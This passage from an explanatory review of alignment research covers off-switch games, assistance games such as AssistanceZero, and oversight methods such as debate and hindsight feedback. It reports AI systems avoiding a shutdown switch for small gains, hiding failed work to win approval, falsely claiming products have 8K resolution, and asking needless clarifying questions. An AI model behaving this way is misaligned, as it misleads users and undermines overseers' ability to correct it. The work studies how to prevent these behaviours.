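But this diagnosis doesn't make the off switch a reliable safeguard. Many researchers wanted an AI that accepts correction precisely because they didn't expect to specify value learning correctly. An AI that accepts correction only when its value learning is correct offers no protection against that failure. Neth makes the same criticism of the prior. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, but specifying the right probabilities for what people might want may be just as hard.

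Uncertainty can still help while an AI is learning, and it may be enough if models of people improve as quickly as AI becomes more powerful. But the AI would have to reason about its uncertainty, and according to Astral Codex Ten, probably no one knows how to get this from deep learning.

Carey's alternative is a switch that doesn't depend on the AI's beliefs. In the example with the reversed sign, suppose the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down when told to. The human can order the safe route, and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. The outcome is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the AI works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The programmers then have to get one small module right instead of the entire prior and reward function.

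The hard-coded switch fails if the AI can find a course of action that gives the human no chance to press it. Rewarding the AI heavily for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Carey also tried giving the AI, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing from that point. The AI then accepted the switch if avoiding it had a small drawback, but avoided it if doing so brought a small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch itself.

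## Can assistance games be solved for realistic tasks and language models?

The arguments about honesty and deference concern an AI that plays an assistance game well. For years nobody could build such an AI except for toy problems, where it usually chose among ten or fewer possible goals on a small grid.

### Why the games are hard

Even when the human's policy is fixed and the game reduces to a POMDP, the AI has to plan over beliefs as well as states. Asking a question doesn't change the state of the world, but it changes what the AI will believe next, and a good plan has to cover every possible answer. The number of possible beliefs grows quickly. With ten possible goals and probabilities in steps of one tenth, there are 92,378 beliefs, and each can occur in any state of the world. Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. If the AI has ten actions at each step and the human has ten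 responses, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions and responses over the next ten steps.

Finding an optimal policy pair is even harder when each player sees something the other doesn't. In the standard game, both players see the same states and actions, so both can calculate the AI's belief about θ. In the NEXP-hard case, both players have private observations and neither knows what the other believes, so each has to plan for everything the other might have seen. NEXP includes every problem solvable in exponential time, so NEXP-hard problems provably have no efficient algorithm, which is only conjectured for NP-hard problems. The file-deletion example also has private observations on both sides, but it is small enough to solve by hand.

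These results rule out an efficient method that solves every game exactly, but a learned approximation could still work well on the games people care about.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero*, which Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, describes the first such approximation for a large game. In the game, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (including air). A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment.

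The reward parameters θ are the plan, which specifies the block type that belongs at each location. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The researchers took the plans from houses that people had built in a previous study and held some out of training for testing. The two players share a reward of +1 for each correct placement or removal and −1 for each incorrect one. The assistant needs to know little about the plan for some tasks, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, but a lot for others, such as adding decorations.

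The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if good rewards followed them. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When it couldn't, it built 0% of the house, and the simulated human took 203 actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noise in the reward, which depends partly on what the human does. For example, if the assistant is 70% sure that a wall continues, placing the next block earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average but still loses a point three times in ten. An untrained assistant guesses much worse, so it learns early on that building loses points and stops building before it has learned to predict the plan.

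The best version of PPO built 7% of the house. It had an additional training signal for placing correct blocks and was rewarded only for its own actions. The researchers warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions abandons the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might benefit from stopping the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

### Searching over guesses about the plan

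Their solution, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation before choosing one. AlphaZero's search needs to know the position and the reward that each move leads to. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden plan, so the network has to predict both. It reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

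- a probability for each action the assistant could take (the policy)
- an estimate of the return from this point on (the value)
- a probability for each block type at each location in the plan
- a probability for each action the human could take next

One round of the search works like this:

1. Choose an assistant action that has done well in earlier rounds, or one that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried.
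2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities and work out the resulting state.
3. Calculate the reward as an average over the predicted plans.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a situation it has not yet explored, and use the value output to estimate the rest.
5. Use the total to update the estimates for every action along the way.

After many rounds, the assistant favours the action that the search chose most often. Suppose the network predicts that an empty location should contain wood with probability 0.7, stone with 0.2 and nothing with 0.1. Placing wood then has an expected reward of 0.4. If the probability of wood were 0.4, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to work elsewhere or watch what the human does next.

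After each batch of games, the researchers train the policy output to match the search's choices and the value output to match the returns that followed. They train the other two outputs on the true plan and the human's actual actions. They can train on the plan because they chose it, although the assistant never sees it while playing.

With the simulated human from the PPO tests, the new assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and used only the policy output, so the search was important only for learning.

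### Choosing a simulated human

The assistant trains with a simulated human, so it may fail with real people if the simulation is poor. The researchers recorded 18 games by five people and compared eight simulated humans with them, including these four:

| Simulated human | Error in predicting real players' actions | House built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, trained with PPO | 12.2 | 99% |
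| Maximises reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitates the recorded players | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitates them, but also searches for reward | 2.0 | 75% |
| *Real players* | | *80%* |

The error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people did. The reward-maximisers predicted people badly and built far too quickly. Pure imitation predicted people well, but its small mistakes accumulated and it made slower progress than real players. piKL, which combines imitation with search, came close to real players on both measures, so the researchers used it for their main assistant.

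The PPO human approximates Boltzmann rationality, the model of human behaviour used in most reward-learning theory. Assistants trained with either of the reward-maximising simulated humans did worst when paired with the other simulated humans. The theorems about wrong human models concern worst cases, but here the standard human model performed badly on an ordinary building task.

### How much the assistant helped

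The researchers used the piKL human to compare the assistant with two others. The first, which resembled an autocomplete tool, had learned to predict the human's next action without access to the plan, and acted when its confidence was high. The second started from the same network and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, as in the supervised fine-tuning that precedes RLHF.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
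|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

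These results are good evidence that an assistant can plan usefully under uncertainty about an enormous number of goals. They are weaker evidence about RLHF, because the experiments did not include a full RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that for language models, supervised fine-tuning alone can come close to RLHF. But their imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded games with an expert, whereas AssistanceZero practised in simulation with a reward that was always correct. A system trained on a large number of human comparisons might have done better than the imitation assistant.

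### What theory can guarantee

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to come close to the best policy pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide such a guarantee for a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, the human sees a new θ and acts. The assistant then responds after seeing the action but not θ, and both receive the same reward.

The assistant's policy assigns a response to each human action, and the human's policy assigns an action to each value of θ. With ten possible values of θ and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, policy pairs. But once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human's best policy is simply to choose the action that gives the highest reward for the current θ. If the assistant's policy is built one response at a time, a new response helps only when it gives a higher reward for some θ than all the existing ones, so it adds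 less when there are already many. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of their maximum.

The same factor applies to the learning algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. If the best pair would earn 0.8 per round, the two learners are guaranteed to approach at least 0.51. Ignoring logarithmic factors, any shortfall from that level halves with sixteen times as many rounds, or with four times as many if the players agree in advance on how sequences of human actions encode assistant policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt this. The limit comes from the hardest games, so a pair may do much better in an ordinary one.

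The guarantee's conditions would also be difficult to meet in practice. The human has to follow a learning algorithm that seldom changes policy, so that the assistant can keep up. The sequence of preferences has to be fixed in advance, which excludes preferences that change in response to what the assistant does. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, which is not allowed in the standard game. With a real user, this would require somebody to tell the assistant how well it had done, and that person might be wrong.

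*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) also identifies games that need no long-term planning about beliefs, studying cases where a single human action can reveal the goal. In its example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two Tetris shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

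Suppose the person wants A but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning expects this move every time from someone who wants A and half the time from someone who wants B. It therefore raises the probability of A to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot also completes B. Whenever the initial probability of A is below one third, nothing the person does on that turn can prevent the mistake, even if the robot thinks they are perfectly rational.

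A pragmatic robot infers that a block at the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have made the unambiguous move of putting it on top. Lazarski and Fisac prove that when every goal in a game can be singled out like this, one round of such reasoning produces an optimal policy pair. In that round, the robot works out what a naive robot would infer, then how a person would act to guide that naive robot, and interprets the person's move accordingly.

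The method has been tested only on simple block-building tasks. Few requests to a chatbot reveal everything in one step, but the example shows how a robot can ignore a clear correction because its model of people is too literal.

### Helping without inferring goals

An assistant could also avoid having to infer what a person wants by trying to increase their control over what happens, which researchers call empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment by the mutual information between the person's current action and the future state, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state. If a person is in a locked room and all four of their possible actions leave them there, the mutual information is zero. If the assistant unlocks the doors so that each action leads to a different room, and the person is equally likely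 to take each action, the mutual information is two bits.

The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment gives a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, that their goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that they can eventually reach any state. The assumption about goals is the least realistic, since most people care about a few outcomes and would never choose most others. The method did well on a grid world with obstacles and on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

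*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant that completes a programmer's text. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. Such an assistant can leave important decisions to the programmer without a model of what they want, but it cannot directly tell whether the programmer values the options it opens up.

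### An assistance game played in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper by sketching a replacement for RLHF for language models. The human's and the assistant's messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. Developers would collect many task descriptions to serve as θ. For each training conversation, they would draw a task and give it to a language model that plays the user. When the conversation ended, another model would use the task description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

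Because the reward comes at the end, asking a clarifying question can increase the reward even though it delays the answer. The researchers also expect the assistant to have less incentive to deceive, since the judge would still give it a low score if it fooled the simulated user.

The sketch depends on the developers choosing the user's goal and recording it before the conversation, so that the judge can check the result against it. Real users' goals aren't recorded in advance, so this reward is available only in simulation. The set of training tasks also serves as the assistant's prior over users' goals. If those tasks all have a tidy solution, the assistant may assume that every user's task has one.

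The judge can also know the goal without knowing what happened. When the assistant reports success, a judge that reads only the conversation is in the same position as the evaluator in the CUDA example. The theorem by Lang and colleagues would then apply to the judge's beliefs instead of the user's. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the judge is as capable as the assistant, which helps it catch errors that are visible in the text but not detect events that leave no trace there.

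Their alternative for programming is more robust. The goal is a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user, and the reward depends on whether the code passes them, so the assistant benefits from finding bugs that the user would never notice. This works only as far as the tests cover what people want, and most requests don't come with tests.

### Training over whole conversations

Several groups have built systems that resemble the sketch. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, with simulated users who had hidden goals. The researchers scored each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation, then combining success at the task with a model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, minus a penalty for length.

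In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code but makes assumptions the user never confirmed, such as that everything should be converted to lower case. The other asks what the user needs. A judge that rated only the immediate reply scored the code higher. The ranking reversed when the rating took into account the next two or three turns, because the questions led to a correct program.

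In simulation, the trained model solved 13.0% of programming problems, up from 9.3%, and 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, up from 11.0%. Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

The model also learned to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. It had partly learned to ask more often whether or not the answer was worth the trouble, perhaps because the reward included interactivity.

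Other systems follow a similar pattern. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists SWEET-RL, which trains agents to collaborate with a simulated human, and UserRL, which trains agents that use tools across a range of simulated environments. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the users are simulated because reinforcement learning can require a great many conversations, each of which would otherwise take a real person's time.

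The simulated users are a weak point because developers usually prompt an ordinary chatbot to play the user, and chatbots are trained to be good assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that they make unusually cooperative and well-organised users, which can make an assistant look better than it is.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare them. The assistant trained with a role-playing chatbot earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots 58% of the time. On a benchmark built from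 real conversations, using a larger simulator improved the assistant only when the simulator was fine-tuned.

This agrees with the Minecraft experiments, where the best training partners also learned from recordings of people. It is harder to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' results, since their role-playing users did produce an assistant that people liked. However, their participants were all drafting documents from a rough idea, where questions are likely to help, and the assistant was trained with a different reward.

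The judges need the same scrutiny. Suh and colleagues showed their judges the user's hidden goal, as the sketch proposes, but used different judges for the benchmark because an assistant trained against one judge can overfit to its biases. Both user studies relied mainly on people's approval of the assistant, so they are good evidence that the assistants were more pleasant or useful to work with. They can't show whether training on sampled goals makes an assistant less likely to mislead people.

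### Writing the beliefs down

An assistant trained this way may or may not keep track of what its user could want. Other researchers have built this tracking into the system around the language model. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, argue that the standard game doesn't fit conversation, because nobody can list the possible goals beforehand and people revise their goals as they talk. For example, someone might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add that it can't contain dairy.

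Ma and colleagues replace the game's fixed θ with a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. A language model proposes candidate sets, removes those that no longer fit, and compares the rest in pairs to estimate which are likely. People can read the resulting list to see which goals the assistant has inferred. The method partly addresses the objection that preferences change, though Ma and colleagues do not claim that it finds optimal behaviour.

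Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the tea calculation to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They note that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't be applied to goals and actions in natural language. Their system, REVOIR, looks one question ahead. A language model suggests several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. The system then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its response. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting now exceeds a penalty for asking.

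The evaluation of REVOIR used household tasks in which a simulated user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also beat an assistant that always asked by around six percentage points.

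In a question-answering task, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, since a correction provides much the same information. The other methods asked more. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, generally asked for less clarification the longer they thought. They seemed to spend the extra effort on improving their answer to one interpretation instead of considering whether that interpretation was right.

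All the users in these tests were simulated, and the system relies on a language model to judge its own options. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the question-answering benchmark against human annotators. The simulated user agreed with the annotators on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and the model that graded answer quality agreed with them in 41 of 57. A grader that disagrees with people this often can still be used to compare methods, but a system trained hard against it would have many errors to exploit.

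### Why few researchers adopted the framework

Laidlaw and colleagues say assistance games have been neglected because planning under uncertainty takes a lot of computation and because the approach needs an accurate human model. They present their results as evidence that both obstacles can be overcome. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that assistance games could also form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

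Shah likes the framework but doubts that it can deliver its safety benefits if advanced AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. Training then amounts to a search for a program that scores well, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. To provide those benefits, that program would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn from watching them. But developers constrain only its behaviour on the training inputs, and many programs could produce that behaviour, including some that don't reason this way. Shah would be more enthusiastic if researchers expected to reach advanced AI through explicit planning or search.

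AssistanceZero uses explicit search during training, but the finished policy plays just as well without it. Good play alone doesn't show whether the policy compares different plans or relies on learned habits. Systems like REVOIR at least record their beliefs explicitly, but a language model produces both the hypotheses and the weight given to each, and nobody can guarantee that these match whatever drives the model's behaviour.

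The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks Russell's proposal almost entirely fails to address the core problems. On this view, designing a learning rule that arrives at a good goal is the same problem as specifying a good goal, and the AI's uncertainty along the way is a distraction. Ngo also suggests that many alignment researchers share this pessimism partly because Russell is far more sceptical of deep learning than they are. The newer AssistanceZero is a deep learning method, which weakens that reason for pessimism but doesn't answer the main objection. Sampling real houses could supply the right prior in Minecraft, but there is no comparable collection of everything people might want from a powerful AI.

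Lawrence Chan, first author of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, concluded in a 2026 retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, that formalisms like the paper's were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. Chan still defends the paper's warning about robots that assume people's preferences are settled. But the paper never explained how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm. It used general-purpose reinforcement learning to find good robot policies for simulated people, and Chan now thinks a simple application to real human data would have been more valuable than most of its theorems.

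Chan also observes that RLHF became the default in a much cruder form than the theorists had proposed, with no human acting alongside the AI. Training with simulated users restores that second player, and the experiments with fine-tuned simulators follow Chan's advice about real data. These methods borrow the assistance game's training set-up, but none includes a check that the AI remains uncertain about its goal and acts accordingly, as Russell's safety argument requires.

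## How do richer models of feedback support debate and other oversight methods?

Training an assistant with simulated users still requires a judge who can tell whether the work succeeded. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot reliably judge without help. Its best-known method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. A plain reward model records only the evaluator's final rating. A richer model of feedback also represents what the evaluator saw, believed and could have asked, and who else was acting. Each oversight method changes one of these factors.

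### What each method changes

Lang and Forré make this link explicit for several methods. In their framework, the methods differ in how they treat the gap between the features that a piece of work really has and those that the evaluator believes it has:

- Standard RLHF assumes that there is no gap, even where there is one.
- Easy-to-hard generalisation collects feedback only on work that evaluators understand correctly, and relies on the reward model to extend what it learns to harder work.
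- Amplified oversight gives evaluators AI help to close the gap everywhere.

If the help closes the gap completely, the feedback leaves no ambiguity. Training on easy cases removes all ambiguity only if those cases cover every feature that matters in the hard ones.

Lang and Forré classify debate as amplified oversight, but their framework doesn't represent the debaters as players with their own rewards. The following table, a reconstruction rather than a published scheme, extends their idea to cover who else acts and when the evaluator gives feedback.

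| Method | What it changes | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Evaluators get help from AI systems trained earlier | Helpers that evaluators can trust |
| Amplification | A person can put subquestions to an AI | Questions that split into manageable parts |
| Debate | A second AI gains by exposing faults | A judge who can settle the last point in dispute |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Evaluators can ask what the model knows | Answers that reflect its knowledge, not their expectations |
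| Hindsight feedback | Evaluators see the consequences before they rate | Accurate forecasts of the consequences |

### The rules of debate

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the steps that lead from ratings to debate. When an output becomes too hard for people to rate, an AI can point out its flaws. The critic may also be wrong, so another AI can criticise the criticism.

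Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, made this into a game:

1. Two debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. Each debater's reward depends only on winning, so one gains exactly what the other loses.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can change the judge's mind again. The judge doesn't have to hear every fact about Alaska and Bali, because two strong debaters will raise the most important points first.

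Debate keeps the reward model but changes the evidence behind the human judge's verdicts. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a network to predict those verdicts and using it to score most debates. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' paper, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, a debater that lies will usually lose to a strong opponent, so honesty becomes the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

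### What the PSPACE theorem proves

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H. "Fast" means that its running time grows as a polynomial in the length of the question. On its own, H can answer questions in the class P. If an AI supplies an answer for H to check, the pair can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. With one claim and one rebuttal, Alice wins if

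∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has some claim x that H accepts whatever rebuttal y Bob makes. Each extra turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large calculation. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims 26. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and since the true numbers are 15 and 10, at least one of her counts must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a false count, Alice splits that half, and after about seven rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up Alice's counts and test whether that number is prime. Because each round halves the range, doubling the range adds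 only one round.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computation. It also proves only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, not that people are suitable judges. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and list ways people might fall short. Judges may reject a true premise because it conflicts with their beliefs. They may also struggle with unfamiliar concepts, or with conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, since a debate explores only one line of argument.

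### When a critic makes honesty pay

A simple calculation shows how a second AI changes the incentive to deceive. Suppose an agent's installation has failed, and the agent can hide the failure or report it. The judge approves 80% of the time when the agent hides the failure and 40% of the time when the agent reports it, so training favours hiding it.

If a critic exposes a fraction q of hidden faults, and the judge always rejects work with an exposed fault, hiding earns approval with probability 0.8(1 − q). This falls below 0.4 once q exceeds 0.5, so honesty becomes the better strategy when the critic exposes more than half of the hidden faults.

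The critic can also do harm, because in a zero-sum game it gains whenever the judge rejects the agent's work, whether or not the accusation is true. If false accusations lead the judge to reject 20% of the honest reports that would otherwise have been approved, only 32% of honest reports are approved, and q has to exceed 0.6. If they lead the judge to reject half, q has to exceed 0.75. The agent therefore needs a chance to answer its critic. Developers already train models for mathematics in a similar way, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

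The value of q depends on what the critic can show. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. In the CUDA example, a critic with the same quiet log as the judge can only voice suspicion, but one that can test whether CUDA is installed and show the judge the result can expose nearly every hidden failure. Debate therefore fixes partial observability only where a debater can produce the missing evidence, and the incentive that Lang and colleagues described remains everywhere else.

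### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem that arises even when the judge is perfect. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

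Suppose Alice divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, so he has a one in ten chance of picking it. Alice then splits the chosen range into ten again. After five rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the false claim every time is one in 100,000, so he almost certainly loses even though he knows that Alice is wrong.

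Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so lying takes her no extra effort. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem only by giving Bob unlimited computation, which would let him factor the number. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave a protocol in which the honest side wins with limited computation. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, its debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

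### Asking for probabilities instead of a rebuttal

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. After Alice has stated her answer and Bob has given the probability that the answer is yes, each round works like this:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
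2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities show that his old one was wrong in the direction she named. She loses if they show the opposite.
4. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the final round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

With the ten ranges, Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of containing no factor and still be certain that the number isn't prime, because one range must contain the smaller factor. Alice has to pick a range where Bob's probability is badly wrong. She can't find the false claim any better than he can, so she will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only 10 percentage points too low, and earn very little from the lie.

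Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice wins therefore applies only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the claim, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps, all necessary, has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure.

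Alice may lose even when she is right if her only argument is unstable. Bob's protection against false arguments doesn't require stability, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

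The guarantee has other limits. An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she raises, so the protocol can't help with conclusions that an AI reaches by intuition and can't break down. The number of subclaims per round must be small, because each additional one multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight. The reward for honesty also shrinks as debates get longer. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, developers would need on the order of 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates to get a useful training signal, though they would need 100,000 if Bob challenged one of ten subclaims at random each time. The result holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

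The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't show that training would find one. It constructs Bob by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the true answers, and obtaining those answers would take exponential computation. An early version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

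### Helping the judge

Unlike debate, recursive reward modelling helps evaluators without having AI systems argue against each other. Developers train an AI system with ordinary human feedback on tasks that people can judge, then use it to help people judge the next system. For example, an assistant trained to find bugs could help reviewers rate code written by a more capable system. If the assistant has learned to overlook the kinds of bugs that its own evaluators missed, the next reward model will also fail to penalise those bugs.

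Irving and colleagues describe amplification as a loop. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, the AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, so it can help more in the next round. Because human time is scarce, they also train models to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

Debate and amplification rely on similar abilities, and Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. They differ in who looks for weaknesses. Amplification needs a tree about ten levels deep to choose the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing pairs. In debate, Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification gains the same advantage if developers train the questioner as an opponent of the answerer. But it is also vulnerable to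 obfuscated arguments, since a set of plausible answers may contain an error that nobody can locate.

Eliciting latent knowledge is meant to give people access to what the AI already knows. An evaluator would question a reporter, a system that translates the AI's internal representation of events into answers. If the reporter translated perfectly, the evaluator's beliefs would match the facts, and Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity would disappear. The evaluator could then ask whether CUDA had been installed. Training the reporter is difficult because feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest one, as Friedl and colleagues proved.

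Evaluators can also make mistakes while checking a claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a single AI and accepts its claim only after it passes enough checks. In their example, the AI says a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records, so the AI can't steer the organiser away from the errors.

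Suppose there are 1,000 requirements and a bad schedule would break at least 50. Each random check misses the problem at most 95% of the time, so 59 checks reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. But if the organiser wrongly fails 1% of correct entries, a perfect schedule passes all 59 checks only 55% of the time. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore model how reliability depends on the person's effort and expertise and on the difficulty of each check.

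### Feedback after the consequences

An evaluator may also judge too early. A shopper may be delighted with a shopping assistant's advice, then discover a week later that the television lacks the feature they wanted. Ratings taken at the end of the conversation depend on what the shopper expects, and the assistant can influence those expectations. *RLHS* calls such ratings foresight feedback and proposes hindsight feedback instead.

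Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the method simulates them. After the conversation, the user decides what to buy. A world model, an AI that predicts what happens next, then generates the outcome, and the evaluator gives a rating after seeing it. The world model can make its prediction without being given the conversation, so that the assistant's claims don't directly influence the outcome. The formal set-up resembles an assistance game, with the user's preferences as hidden parameters and the user acting on what the assistant tells them.

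The researchers trained small language models as shopping assistants, using a larger model as both the world model and the evaluator. With ordinary feedback, ratings rose during training while users' true utility fell. In one case, this assistant claimed two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

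They then tested the assistants with 200 people. Utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
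| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

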